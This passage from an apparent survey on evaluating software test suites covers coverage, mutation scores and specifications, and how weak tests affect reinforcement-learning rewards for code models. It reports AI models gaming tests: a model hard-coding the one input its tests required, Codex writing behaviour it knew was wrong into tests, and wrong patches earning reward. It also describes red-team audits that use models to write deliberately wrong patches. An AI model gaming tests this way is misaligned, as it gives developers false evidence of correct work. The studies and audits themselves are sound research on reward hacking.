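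After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each tool revealed no further wrong results. The $3/n$ rule therefore puts the failure rate below about 1.5 in 100,000, with 95% confidence, for programs like those the tools generate. The compiler had failed on many programs outside its original tests, as Lattner predicted, but its design was general enough that a few repairs made it work on a wide range of new programs. Better tests were easy to produce in this case because the tools could generate unlimited inputs and determine the right answers by calculation or by comparing compilers.

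The two tools use only part of the C language, and they do not measure how efficient the compiled code is or how well the compiler itself is written. Regehr writes that he does not know whether Codex's fixes are good in any sense beyond seeming to work, and that he does not want to study the code to find out.

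## What coverage and mutation scores say about a test suite

Most projects have nothing comparable to the program generators Regehr used on Claude's compiler. Developers usually judge a test suite by a score computed from the suite and the code it tests, most often coverage and sometimes the mutation score.

### Full coverage without a check

Suppose a shop charges 5 for delivery, but delivers free to members and on orders of 50 or more:

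```python
def delivery_fee(total, member):
    fee = 5
    if total >= 50 or member:
        fee = 0
    return fee

def test_large_order():
    assert delivery_fee(80, False) is not None
```

An order of 80 runs all four lines of the function's body, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, and this test makes the `if` true but never false, so branch coverage is 50%. A second test, `assert delivery_fee(20, False) is not None`, raises it to 100%. Neither test checks the amount of the fee, so a function that charged everyone 1,000 would pass both.

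To compute a mutation score, a tool makes one small change to the code at a time and runs the suite on each altered copy, called a mutant. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. For example, a loop that counts up by one and stops when `index == 10` also stops at 10 if the condition is `index >= 10`. The score leaves these equivalent mutants out:

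$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants not equivalent to the original}}.$$

The table shows six mutants of the delivery function and three suites. The first suite has the two tests above. The second uses the same two orders but requires the exact fees, 0 and 5. The third adds an order of exactly 50 and a member's order of 20, both of which should have free delivery.

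| Change to the code | "Not None" | Exact fees, two orders | Exact fees, four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fee = 5` becomes `fee = 6` | survives | killed | killed |
| `>=` becomes `>` | survives | survives | killed |
| `or` becomes `and` | survives | killed | killed |
| `or member` disappears | survives | survives | killed |
| `fee = 0` becomes `fee = 1` | survives | killed | killed |
| `fee = 0` disappears | survives | killed | killed |
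| Mutation score | 0% | 67% | 100% |

All three suites have 100% line and branch coverage, but their mutation scores differ. A tester can work out the two missing tests from the mutants that survive the second suite.

### Whether coverage tracks fault detection

The delivery example was built to make coverage look bad. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, measured how well coverage works on five large Java programs, including a compiler and a database. They drew random subsets of each program's own tests, 1,000 at each size, with sizes of 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on up to 3,000 where the program had enough tests. For each of the resulting 31,000 suites, they measured coverage and the share of mutants killed.

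Larger suites tend to have higher coverage and to kill more mutants, so the two measures would rise together even if coverage itself made no difference. The researchers therefore compared suites of the same size as well as suites of all sizes together. They measured the correlation with Kendall's τ. For two suites picked at random, τ is the chance that the one with higher coverage kills more mutants, minus the chance that it kills fewer.

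Across suites of all sizes, τ for line coverage was between 0.81 and 0.95. Among suites of the same size it always fell, usually to a level that Inozemtseva and Holmes call low to moderate. For Apache POI, a Microsoft Office file library, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. At 0.46, the suite with higher coverage is the better one about 73% of the time. For Joda Time, a date library, τ fell to about zero, so higher coverage did not indicate a better suite.

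Stricter kinds of coverage did no better. One of them resembles a criterion that American aviation rules require for the most critical aircraft software, but it ranked the suites almost exactly as line coverage did. The researchers concluded that low coverage helps find code that needs more tests, but that a coverage target is unlikely to produce an effective suite.

One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers treated every mutant that a program's full suite missed as equivalent to the original program, which excluded up to 35% of a program's mutants. Some of those mutants presumably revealed real gaps in the developers' tests.

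### The dispute over suite size

Six years later, Holmes and seven other researchers criticised this method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They argue that comparing random suites of equal size does not answer a question that developers have. Developers don't choose tests at random, but add each one because it does something that the existing tests do not.

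Holding size fixed can also hide a real benefit of measuring coverage. Suppose a developer uses coverage to find lines that no test runs and writes tests for them. As a result, the suite grows, its coverage rises and it catches more faults. Comparing only suites of the same size removes most of this variation in coverage, so the remaining correlation between coverage and fault detection is bound to be weaker.

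Chen and colleagues instead simulated a developer who uses coverage or mutation score to choose tests. For each of 231 real faults in Java programs, they went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it covered something new. In a second procedure, they kept a test only if it killed a new mutant. They repeated each procedure 100 times and compared the resulting suites with random suites of the same size.

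Choosing tests by coverage and choosing them by mutants both found more faults than random selection. Until coverage was complete, choosing tests by coverage worked at least as well as choosing the same number by mutants. But coverage stopped being useful for choosing new tests much sooner than mutants did. The best procedure used coverage until it was complete and then switched to mutants, which is close to what Google does. The researchers also removed tests from suites that detected a fault. Most of the reduced suites that still killed all the same mutants still detected the fault, but those that kept only their coverage often missed it.

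These results are compatible with the advice from 2014. Coverage is useful for deciding what to test next, but it is poor evidence that a suite is finished.

### Whether artificial faults stand in for real ones

Most of this research uses mutants as the faults to be found. This is convenient, but programmers do not make mistakes by swapping `>=` for `>` at random, so mutants may not resemble real faults. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) checked whether they do, using 357 real faults from five Java programs. For each fault, the study compared the developers' test suite with and without a test that exposes it. If mutants resemble real faults, adding that test should kill at least one more mutant.

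It did for 73% of the faults. Coverage would have been a worse guide, because it rose for only 46% of the added tests, compared with 75% for the mutation score. Even among tests that left coverage unchanged, 59% raised the mutation score. But those tests killed only two more mutants on average, so a suite can miss a serious fault and still have nearly the same mutation score.

For another 10% of the faults, Just and colleagues thought that better mutation tools would produce a suitable mutant. For the last 17%, or 63 faults, they saw no practical way to produce one. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to change or rewrite it. Another fault was in code that checked whether either of two integers was zero by testing `u * v == 0`, which is also true when both are 65,536 because the product overflows to 0 in Java's 32-bit arithmetic. No standard small edit to the corrected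 condition, `u == 0 || v == 0`, produces that mistake.

Papadakis and colleagues cast doubt on mutants in 2018, when they found only weak correlations between mutation scores and the detection of real faults among suites of equal size. Chen and colleagues reanalysed their data and traced much of the weakness to the statistics. For one fault, 23 of the 6,068 available tests detect it. A random suite with a tenth of the tests therefore detects it with probability of about

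$$1 - 0.9^{23} \approx 0.91.$$

Since almost every suite succeeds, the outcomes vary little, and their correlation with the mutation score could not exceed about 0.56 even if the score predicted them perfectly. For 15% of the faults, the maximum possible correlation at this size was below 0.1.

Most mutants still do not look much like known bugs. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults by how many tests failed and why. It found that 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. A suite can probably raise its mutation score a lot by killing mutants that matter little.

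### Suites written by agents

Coding agents now write many of the tests used to check agents' code. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (2026), Pasternak, Langley and colleagues deleted the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust, then had Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cursor with Grok 4.6 write new ones. On average, all three agents' suites covered more code and killed more mutants than the human suites. The lead was smaller on larger projects, and Codex only matched the human tests on projects with 5,000 to 10,000 lines.

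Much of the advantage came from the number of tests. Claude Code wrote about seven times as many tests as the human developers, and each covered 2.2 lines on average, compared with 8.5 for a human test and 11.6 for a Codex test.

Pasternak and colleagues also replaced the body of every function with a stub that does nothing, and reran the tests. Some still passed, so they had not been checking the functions' behaviour. The share of such tests was highest for Claude Code on average, and it rose from Python to C++ to Rust. This check misses weak tests that happen to fail on the stub. The Python stub returns `None`, so the two `is not None` tests of the delivery fee would fail and would not be caught.

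A more serious problem is a test with a wrong expected result. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 runs in which Codex wrote tests and found a faulty check in the finished suite in 11.1% of them. In some of these, Codex had identified the code as wrong but still wrote the wrong behaviour into the test. This likely happens because agents working from existing code write tests to pass on that code. In the sorting example from Liang and colleagues, a test copied from code that wrongly sorts the original list would require that list to change.

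Such tests do not lower a mutation score. If a leap-year function wrongly accepts 1900, the test `assert is_leap(1900) == True` passes on the original code and can kill mutants as well as any correct test. The score measures how well the tests detect changes in the code's present behaviour, including its mistakes. Over-strict tests of the kind that caused trouble in SWE-bench can even raise the score, since a test that requires the exact wording of an error message kills every mutant that changes the wording.

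### Rewarding a model for killing mutants

The delivery example also shows what could happen if a developer trained a model to write tests and rewarded it for coverage. Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, give coverage no weight in their training reward for this reason. They argue that it adds little to the mutation score and would encourage assertions like `f(x) is not None`. The basic reward for a suite that runs is

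$$q = 0.2 \times \text{share of tests that pass on the reference program} + 0.8 \times \text{mutation score}.$$

A short suite gets a bonus if no other suite in the group beats it on both quality and length. Each test also gets credit for the mutants it is the first to kill.

On a benchmark of Python library functions, training raised the mutation score of a small model's tests from 14.5% to 49.9%, with an average of 2.6 tests per function. Line coverage rose from 21.6% to 63.1%, although the reward did not include coverage. On a set of contest problems, the model's tests caught 44.6% of the wrong programs that people had submitted, up from 11.6%.

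The experiments do not show how much the choice of reward mattered. A version trained on the basic reward alone reached only 18.9% on the library functions, so most of the gain came from the bonus and the credit for individual tests. The planned comparisons also included no version rewarded for coverage. On the library functions, only 68.8% of the trained model's tests passed on the reference program, so many of its tests may still reject correct code.

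### Searching for wrong programs that a suite accepts

A more direct way to judge a suite is to look for wrong programs among those that have passed it. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this with AtCoder, a programming-contest site that judges entries on hidden tests. The researchers gave five coding agents the statements of 106 problems and one correct solution to each, but not the official tests or the programs being checked. Each agent wrote a suite of up to 50 inputs per problem, and the researchers ran these suites on 20,375 human-written programs that AtCoder had accepted.

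When a program's output differed from the expected output, the program, the expected output or the input could be wrong. The researchers took the expected output from eight accepted solutions and used slow but simple solutions to resolve disagreements. A separate checker, written from the problem statement, rejected invalid inputs. Codex's tests at first flagged 729 programs, but the researchers cleared 125 of them after a larger pool of accepted solutions agreed with those programs' outputs. Another 15 differed only by rounding.

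That left 589 wrong programs the official tests had accepted, or 2.9% of the sample. The five agents together found 906, or 4.4%. People checked 203 of these findings and overturned none. The true number is probably higher, because each agent had only 50 inputs per problem.

The official suites were still slightly better at catching known errors. When Xie and colleagues reran them on programs that AtCoder had rejected, they caught 93.6% of the logic errors, compared with 91.9–93.2% for the agents' suites. Codex's tests missed 1,136 wrong programs that the official tests caught, so they work better as an addition to the official tests than as a replacement.

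### Properties and specifications

All the tests so far state the right answer for particular inputs. A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. Hypothesis, one of the two libraries that METR's agent worked on, is such a tool for Python. With it, a test of a sorting function could look like this:

```python
@given(lists(integers()))
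def test_sort(xs):
    before = list(xs)
    result = my_sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(before)
    assert xs == before
```

The three assertions check that the result is in order, that it contains the same numbers as the input, and that the input is unchanged. Nobody has to work out any expected lists. The assertions apply to all inputs, but the tool tries only some, 100 by default, so it can miss a rare failure. The test can also miss bugs if its assertions are incomplete. Without the `Counter` line, a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

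A proof removes the sampling. In a language such as Dafny, a programmer writes a formal specification, which consists of a precondition that inputs must meet and a postcondition that outputs must meet. A verifier then tries to prove that the program satisfies it for every permitted input. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, show how little this can guarantee. Their example is a program that returns the largest number $m$ in an array $a$ of natural numbers. Its specification requires that if $a$ is not empty, then

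$$m \ge a_k \quad \text{for every position } k.$$

The program returns the maximum, so the proof succeeds. But the specification doesn't require $m$ to be one of the array's elements, so for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] it also permits 100. It permits 14, the sum of the numbers, so a program that added up the array would be provably correct too. In the extreme case, a programmer can write the postcondition `true`, which every program satisfies.

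Let $B_P$ be the set of input-output pairs that the program can produce and $B_S$ the set that the specification permits. The verifier proves that $B_P \subseteq B_S$, but it does not check how much larger $B_S$ is.

The SpecRL system estimates this by running the program, changing its outputs to wrong ones, and counting how many of the resulting input-output pairs the specification rejects. This works like a mutation score for specifications. Of four wrong pairs in the example, the specification above rejects only one, the answer 3 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. With the missing requirement added, it rejects three. The fourth pair has an empty array, for which the program returns −1, so a specification must also cover that case to reject all four. If the requester wanted an error message for an empty array, the better-scoring specification would require the wrong behaviour. Huang and colleagues acknowledge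 that their measure compares a specification with the program and cannot recover intent that is not in the code.

Starting from the requester's words avoids copying the code's mistakes, but someone still has to interpret those words. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn descriptions of programming problems into specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Each specification has two postconditions, one that defines a correct answer and one that a computer can run on test cases. The researchers proved that the two agree on all valid inputs. They also reviewed 300 of the problems by hand, all of which had already passed their test cases and a review by other language models. They found nine errors in which both postconditions contained the same misunderstanding.

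### A rule missing from both code and tests

Suppose the shop also charges 20 to send orders of 1,000 or more by insured courier, but the programmer forgot to code this rule. The function charges nothing for an order of 1,200. The table shows the results of applying each method to this function and the suite of four exact tests.

| Method | What a bad result reveals | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Line and branch coverage | code that no test runs | 100% |
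| Mutation score | a change to the code that no test notices | 6 of 6 killed |
| Emptying the function | tests that pass without it | none |
| Property-based test | an input that breaks a stated rule | members never pay more than other customers |
| Formal proof | code that departs from its specification | free for members and from 50 upwards, otherwise 5 |

Every result is perfect because the code for the courier rule was never written, which leaves no lines for a test to miss and nothing for a tool to alter, and because the person who wrote the property and the specification also forgot the rule. Someone who compared the tests with the shop's written request might notice the omission, as the agents did with AtCoder's problem statements. But the shop owner may never have written this rule down, whereas contest organisers try to put every rule in the statement.

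## Training on three tests per problem or a hundred

In July 2026 Zhang trained the same small models twice, once on about three tests per problem and once on about a hundred, and the two versions were almost equally good. The weaker tests ought to have produced worse models. When a suite that supplies a training reward accepts a wrong program, the model becomes more likely to write similar programs later, whereas the same mistake in scoring a finished model affects only that program.

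### MBPP and EvalPlus

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced the problems that Zhang used, a collection called Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP). It has 974 short Python exercises written by people with a basic knowledge of the language. Each comes with a description, a solution and three tests.

One exercise asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. The tests remove "l" from "hello", "a" from "abcda" and "P" from "PHP". The character occurs exactly twice in each string, so a function that deletes every occurrence passes. All the solutions that Austin and colleagues sampled from their best model did this. When the researchers wrote harder tests for 50 of the exercises, the model's count of solved exercises fell from 33 to 29, so about 12% of the apparent successes were wrong.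 Gaming the tests was much rarer, but in one case the model read the tests and wrote a function that returned "yes" only for 383, the one number it had to accept to pass.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a system called EvalPlus to write larger suites automatically. They first applied it to HumanEval, the similar collection of 164 exercises, in four steps:

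1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing inputs, and proposes about 30 new inputs.
2. A program makes random changes to these inputs according to their type. It adds 1 to a number, for example, or repeats an item in a list. This gives about 1,000 more inputs per exercise.
3. Preconditions that the researchers wrote by hand for about half the exercises discard invalid inputs.
4. The reference solution runs on each remaining input, and its output becomes the expected answer.

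When the average number of tests per exercise rose from 9.6 to 764.1, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, had scored slightly below ChatGPT on the original tests but scored above it on the new ones.

Most of the new tests were redundant. Liu and colleagues found that a selection of about 16 per exercise lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%, nearly as far as the full suite did. They also compared three ways of choosing the tests. The most effective was to choose tests that caught the same wrong programs by other models as the full suite did, which lowered GPT-4's score to 78.7%. Tests chosen to kill the same mutants lowered it to 82.9%, and tests chosen to preserve the full suite's branch coverage lowered it to 86.0%.

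Step 4 uses the reference solution as the oracle. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. They rewrote those solutions. The EvalPlus project later extended 378 MBPP exercises in the same way to create MBPP+, which averages 105.4 generated tests per exercise, compared with 3.1 original tests. Some of the reference solutions behind those tests were also wrong, which complicates Zhang's results.

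### One group of eight attempts

Zhang trained the models with GRPO, which judges each attempt against the others in its group, using groups of eight. If $k$ of $n$ attempts pass the suite, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the push that each attempt receives is

$$\text{pass: } +\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}, \qquad \text{fail: } -\sqrt{\frac{k}{n-k}}.$$

Suppose that three of the eight attempts are right, one is wrong but passes the three original tests, and four fail. Then four attempts pass, so $k = 4$, and each pass gets +1 and each failure gets −1. A suite that caught the wrong program would reduce $k$ to 3.

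| Attempts | Original tests | Tests that catch the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right | +1 | +1.29 |
| 1 wrong, passes the original tests | +1 | −0.77 |
| 4 wrong, fail the original tests | −1 | −0.77 |

The push is stronger when passes are rare. If the wrong program were the only one of the eight to pass, it would get +2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the group.

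### Almost no difference on new problems

Zhang's main model was Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang trained one version with rewards from the original MBPP tests and another with rewards from the generated tests alone. Both versions trained on the same 250 problems for 400 steps with the same settings, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds. Zhang also repeated the whole experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

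Zhang preregistered the main comparisons by writing down the measurements and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data. This prevents a researcher from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking answer. Zhang found other results by looking at the data afterwards and labels those exploratory.

After training, each version wrote eight solutions to each of 128 other MBPP problems and 164 HumanEval problems, and Zhang scored them on the generated tests. The version trained on the larger suite scored 0.20 percentage points higher, and the gap was below 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a gap under 1.5 points. The other two models also met this criterion overall, although Llama's result was too uncertain to meet it on the MBPP problems alone.

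During training, however, the version with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward. A developer who judged that version by its reward would have greatly overestimated its ability. The larger suite was clearly worth having for measuring a model's ability, even though it hardly changed the model.

The small gap is less reassuring because both versions improved by only about 2 points on the held-out problems. The experiment can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of that gain. It also had no version trained on random rewards, which other researchers have found can raise a model's mathematics scores considerably, so it is unclear how much of the 2 points came from learning to pass either suite.

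### Where the wrong rewards went

A suspect pass is a program that passes the original tests but fails the generated ones. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 solutions to each problem to estimate where suspect passes would occur. A problem's leakiness is the share of its passing solutions that are suspect.

This check was a good predictor of wrong rewards. Across 216 problems, the rank correlation between leakiness and the share of suspect passes during training was 0.80, and adjusting for problem difficulty barely changed it. On the 77 training problems with some measured leakiness, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were suspect, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

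| Finding | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the check before training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | yes |
| Difference in suspect share between leaky and other problems | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points | yes |
| Suspect passes that Zhang verified as wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% | no |

About half of the wrong rewards came from 18 of the 250 problems, so a developer could run the check and repair the worst suites first. The check can miss leaks, because 16 attempts may not include the relevant mistake. Programs from the training runs later revealed leaks on 74 problems that the check had passed as clean.

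Zhang also checked for harm on the leaky held-out problems. After training on the original tests, Qwen did 1.6 points worse on them, but DeepSeek did 1.4 points better. This analysis was exploratory, and the two results give no consistent reason to think that models improve less on leaky problems.

### Half of the suspect programs were wrong

A suspect pass can be a correct program that a faulty test rejects. Zhang wrote rules for telling such programs from wrong ones and applied them to all 2,821 suspect passes from Qwen's training. By these rules, 1,342 (47.57%) were wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because many of the suspect passes come from the same few problems. Suspect passes made up about 15% of the rewarded programs, so roughly 7% of the rewards went to programs that Zhang verified as wrong.

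The other suspect programs failed for several reasons, many of them faults in the generated tests. One exercise asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters. Its reference solution discards the longest run when it reaches a later one, so it returns 0 for "Aaa" instead of 1. This gives 48 of the exercise's 102 generated tests wrong expected answers, so a correct solution could never earn a reward from this suite. In other cases, the tests used decimal numbers where the exercise called for integers, required a specific behavior that the description left open, or rejected a correct program for being slow.

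Zhang's estimate fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as the rules covered more of these faults. New rules could only lower the figure, so the revisions did not favour the claim that wrong code received reward. But they show how hard it is to count errors when the stronger suite is also unreliable. In an early manual check, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on quirks of the tests.

The larger suite thus rejected more wrong programs than the smaller one, but also more correct ones. Training on it pushed the model away from some mistakes and some correct solutions. This may be one reason the extra tests helped so little, though Zhang did not check this by training a third version on a corrected suite.

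In another exploratory test, Zhang asked stronger models to identify the DeepSeek and Llama models' verified mistakes by reading the code without running it. Given one wrong program and one right one, GPT-5.6 would rate the right one higher about 96% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model than the one in the training experiment, scored 89–90%, but only 62% on its own solutions to MBPP problems. MiMo-v2.5-Pro, from another company, did no better on those solutions, so bias towards its own work probably doesn't explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's low score. A strong model may be able to correct the reward for a weak model by reading its code, but these results offer less hope that it can do the same for another strong model.

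### Selection or learned exploitation

Training on a weak suite could merely select mistakes that the model already makes, or it could teach the model to exploit what the tests miss. If the model is learning to exploit the tests, the share of passing programs that are suspect should grow as training continues.

The share of passing programs that were suspect did not grow with training. For Qwen, it was 15.3% before training, 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. It stayed flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek. In a separate preregistered experiment, Zhang trained new copies of DeepSeek and Llama for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and found no growth in the share of groups whose passes were all suspect. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong evidence against growth, but the Llama runs had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points.

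Zhang also looked at 11 problems on which suspect programs kept giving the same wrong output. The untrained models had already made these mistakes. On 9 of the 11, the wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' suspect passes as among the trained models'. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs that Zhang verified as wrong were different, so the model was not repeating one trick. A search for signs of deliberate hacking found none. From this exploratory evidence, Zhang infers that training selected existing mistakes and did not teach the models to exploit the tests.

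Giving every passing program the same reward would keep the share of wrong programs among them flat. Suppose that on some problem a model writes a right program 30% of the time, a wrong one that passes 10% of the time, and a failing one 60% of the time. Training reinforces right and wrong passes equally on average, so both become more common by about the same factor. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 80%, the model will write right programs 60% of the time and wrong ones that pass 20% of the time, so a quarter of the passes are still wrong.

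Selection therefore does some harm. In this example, the model writes twice as many undetected mistakes as before, though also twice as many correct programs. On a problem the model never solves correctly, every program rewarded for passing is wrong. In Qwen's training, every passing program was suspect in 11.9% of the groups that had at least one.

The inference also applies only to small models, short problems and brief training. The 800-step runs reused the same 250 problems, so they did not test whether a wider range of problems would give the models more to exploit. A larger model might recognise a gap in the tests that a 1.5-billion-parameter model would miss. MBPP solutions are only a few lines long, and on *SpecBench* the difference between results on visible and hidden tests grew with program size.

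### Persistent errors and random noise

Many studies of imperfect rewards add random errors to a reliable checker. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped verdicts at random and redrew the errors each time training returned to a problem. Zhang reports that they saw little damage with up to 15% noise. Plesner and colleagues warn that "real verifiers have asymmetric errors and persistent biases".

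Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong attempts. If its errors are random, any particular wrong program passes one time in ten, while a right program passes every time. Over many attempts, training therefore pushes the model away from every wrong program. If the errors are persistent, a tenth of the wrong attempts are programs that pass every time, and these get the same reward as right programs however long training lasts.

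Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out a theory for the average case. Let

$$J = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

If $J$ is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear and noise only slows the learning. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over, and if it is zero, training favours neither right nor wrong answers. The MBPP suites have a positive $J$ overall because they reject most wrong programs. But when one wrong program that always passes is compared with right programs that also always pass, the same formula gives exactly zero. That fits the flat share in two of Zhang's three models better than the overall $J$ does.

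Persistent errors can do much more harm than Zhang observed. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into the checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted approximate answers, nearly every wrong answer passed by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned a reward, so the model had little left to learn from and stopped improving at a lower level than with a reliable checker. With an error tied to the word "python", training collapsed and the true reward fell to nearly zero. Moderate random noise only delayed learning, as did a persistent error that the model could hardly exploit.

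The important difference between the arithmetic problems and MBPP may be how widely one trick works. A model that learns to give approximate answers can use them on every arithmetic problem, whereas deleting all occurrences of a character earns a reward on one MBPP problem but doesn't help on the next. If so, a developer should worry most about gaps that many test suites share, even if each suite accepts few wrong programs.

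### Gains on contest problems

Two studies on programming-contest problems found that training on better tests produced better models. Both changed the quality of the tests while keeping the number per problem the same, and measured the resulting models on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated benchmark of such problems.

In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write programs that generate ordinary and extreme inputs, and kept an input only if two known correct solutions gave matching answers. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RobustTests, in which a language model writes nearly correct programs and then looks for tests that catch them. The system groups tests that catch the same programs and picks some from each group, so the final suite covers many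 kinds of mistake.

| | Klear-CodeTest | RobustTests |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
| Tests per problem | 16 | about 40 |
| Score after training on existing tests | 57.3% | 65.4% |
| Score after training on new tests | 59.1% | 67.8% |
| Gain from the new tests | 1.8 points | 2.4 points |

Qwen3-4B scored 54.1% before training, so even training on the existing tests in the first study produced most of the improvement. The new tests helped mainly on medium and hard problems. On easy problems, the two trained versions scored 98.5% and 98.6%.

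The comparison in Klear-CodeTest doesn't fully isolate the effect of the tests, because the two versions may also have trained on different problems. Fu and colleagues removed problems that the model never solved, but judged this separately with each set of tests, then kept 3,000 problems for each version. They also removed problems whose only test already appeared in the description, because a model could pass by printing the answer.

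The RobustTests paper's main result is a 3-point gain, to 68.4%, but part of that gain comes from a change to the reward. Under the changed reward, a program that passes every test gets 1.1, one that passes none gets −0.1, and any other gets a tenth of its pass rate. This change, which the table leaves out, added about half a point, and the better tests added the other 2.4.

Li and colleagues had found no reliable benefit from using the pass rate as the reward. This version limits partial credit more tightly, so a program that fails any test scores at most 0.1. These small scores still matter in GRPO because, if no attempt in a group passes every test, dividing by the standard deviation scales the differences between partial scores up to the usual size. That would explain why multiplying the pass rate by 0.05 or 0.20 gave similar results, while multiplying it by zero gave clearly worse ones.

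Partial credit also softens the effect of false rejections, which were common. An automatic filter removed about 30% of the tests that the language model generated because their inputs were invalid. Zhang and colleagues inspected the remaining tests by hand and found that about 10% were still invalid. If these were spread evenly, each suite of 40 tests would contain about four, and few correct programs would pass all 40. The invalid tests are probably concentrated in certain problems, or many of them are harmless to most correct programs.

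Without the filter, the model trained on the new tests scored 66.0%, only 0.6 points above the model trained on the existing ones. Most of the gain therefore depended on avoiding false rejections, not just on catching more mistakes. How the tests were written also mattered. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes another system that generates tests for contest problems. In the RobustTests comparison, a model trained on that system's tests scored 65.3%, no better than the model trained on the existing tests.

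Neither study reports repeated training runs or error bars for these scores, so some of the gains could be due to chance. If they are real, several differences could explain why Zhang found no such effect. The contest studies used larger models on harder problems, where fewer attempts are correct, so the same rate of false acceptance makes a larger share of the passing attempts wrong. Their new test suites were also designed or filtered more carefully than the MBPP+ tests, which contain known faults.

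Contest problems may also offer a shortcut that works on many problems. Many of them can be solved by trying every possibility, which is simple but too slow for large inputs. A suite with only small inputs would reward that approach on one problem after another, and the model could learn it as a habit. Fu and colleagues specifically asked for inputs that make such programs fail. Nobody has tested whether blocking this shortcut explains the gains, for example by adding only large inputs to a weak suite.

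## Strengthening the tests that train repository agents

Agents that repair real software usually train on tasks built like those in SWE-bench, where a patch earns the reward if it passes the tests. Task builders normally check only that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch. They don't check the tests against other patches, though an agent will write many during training.

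### Attacking the tests

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for loose tests by having Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches and running each one in the task's own environment. A task counted as hackable if at least one wrong patch passed. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the model had two further rounds in which it could see why its earlier patches had failed. For 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a public training collection, it had one attempt per task.

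The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported hackable tests on 28.5% of the SWE-bench tasks (14 of 49) and 25% of the R2E-Gym tasks that gave a clear result (4 of 16). Zhang cited these figures as a reason for the small-model experiment on MBPP. Rajan has since lowered the SWE-bench figure to 22.4%, because on three of the 14 tasks the only "wrong" patches that passed were the reference fix. A reader who checked the other 11 tasks found genuine hacks on eight. Only four tasks had a passing patch that went wrong on an input mentioned in the issue. A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could see 30 lines of the reference patch and in a single run found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference for 28 of the 49 tasks.

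These rates describe what the tests would accept, but a model in training may never write such patches. Rajan therefore also examined patches that had already earned a reward. In 5,016 recorded attempts from the SWE-smith project, 324 of the rewarded patches were wrong (about 6%), and in 384 from an NVIDIA collection, 9 were (2.3%). Both figures are lower bounds, and language models made all the judgements. In two of the nine NVIDIA cases, the tests checked only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch that ignored the issue could earn full reward.

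### An audit of 17,861 tasks

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), from the data company Snowflake and three universities, audited many more tasks and then trained a model on repaired ones. They started with 21,099 tasks from the public collections R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. Of these, 17,861 passed the usual check that the tests distinguish the old code from the fixed code.

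An agent running the model Qwen3.8-27B then examined each task, with access to the issue, the tests, the reference patch and a command line. It had to decide whether the reference patch fixes the issue, whether the tests check what the issue asks for, and whether the issue states everything the tests require. To answer the second question, the agent wrote two kinds of patch and ran them through the same program that computes the reward during training:

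- A plausible wrong patch, written from the issue alone, might fix only the reported case. If it earned full reward, the tests were too loose.
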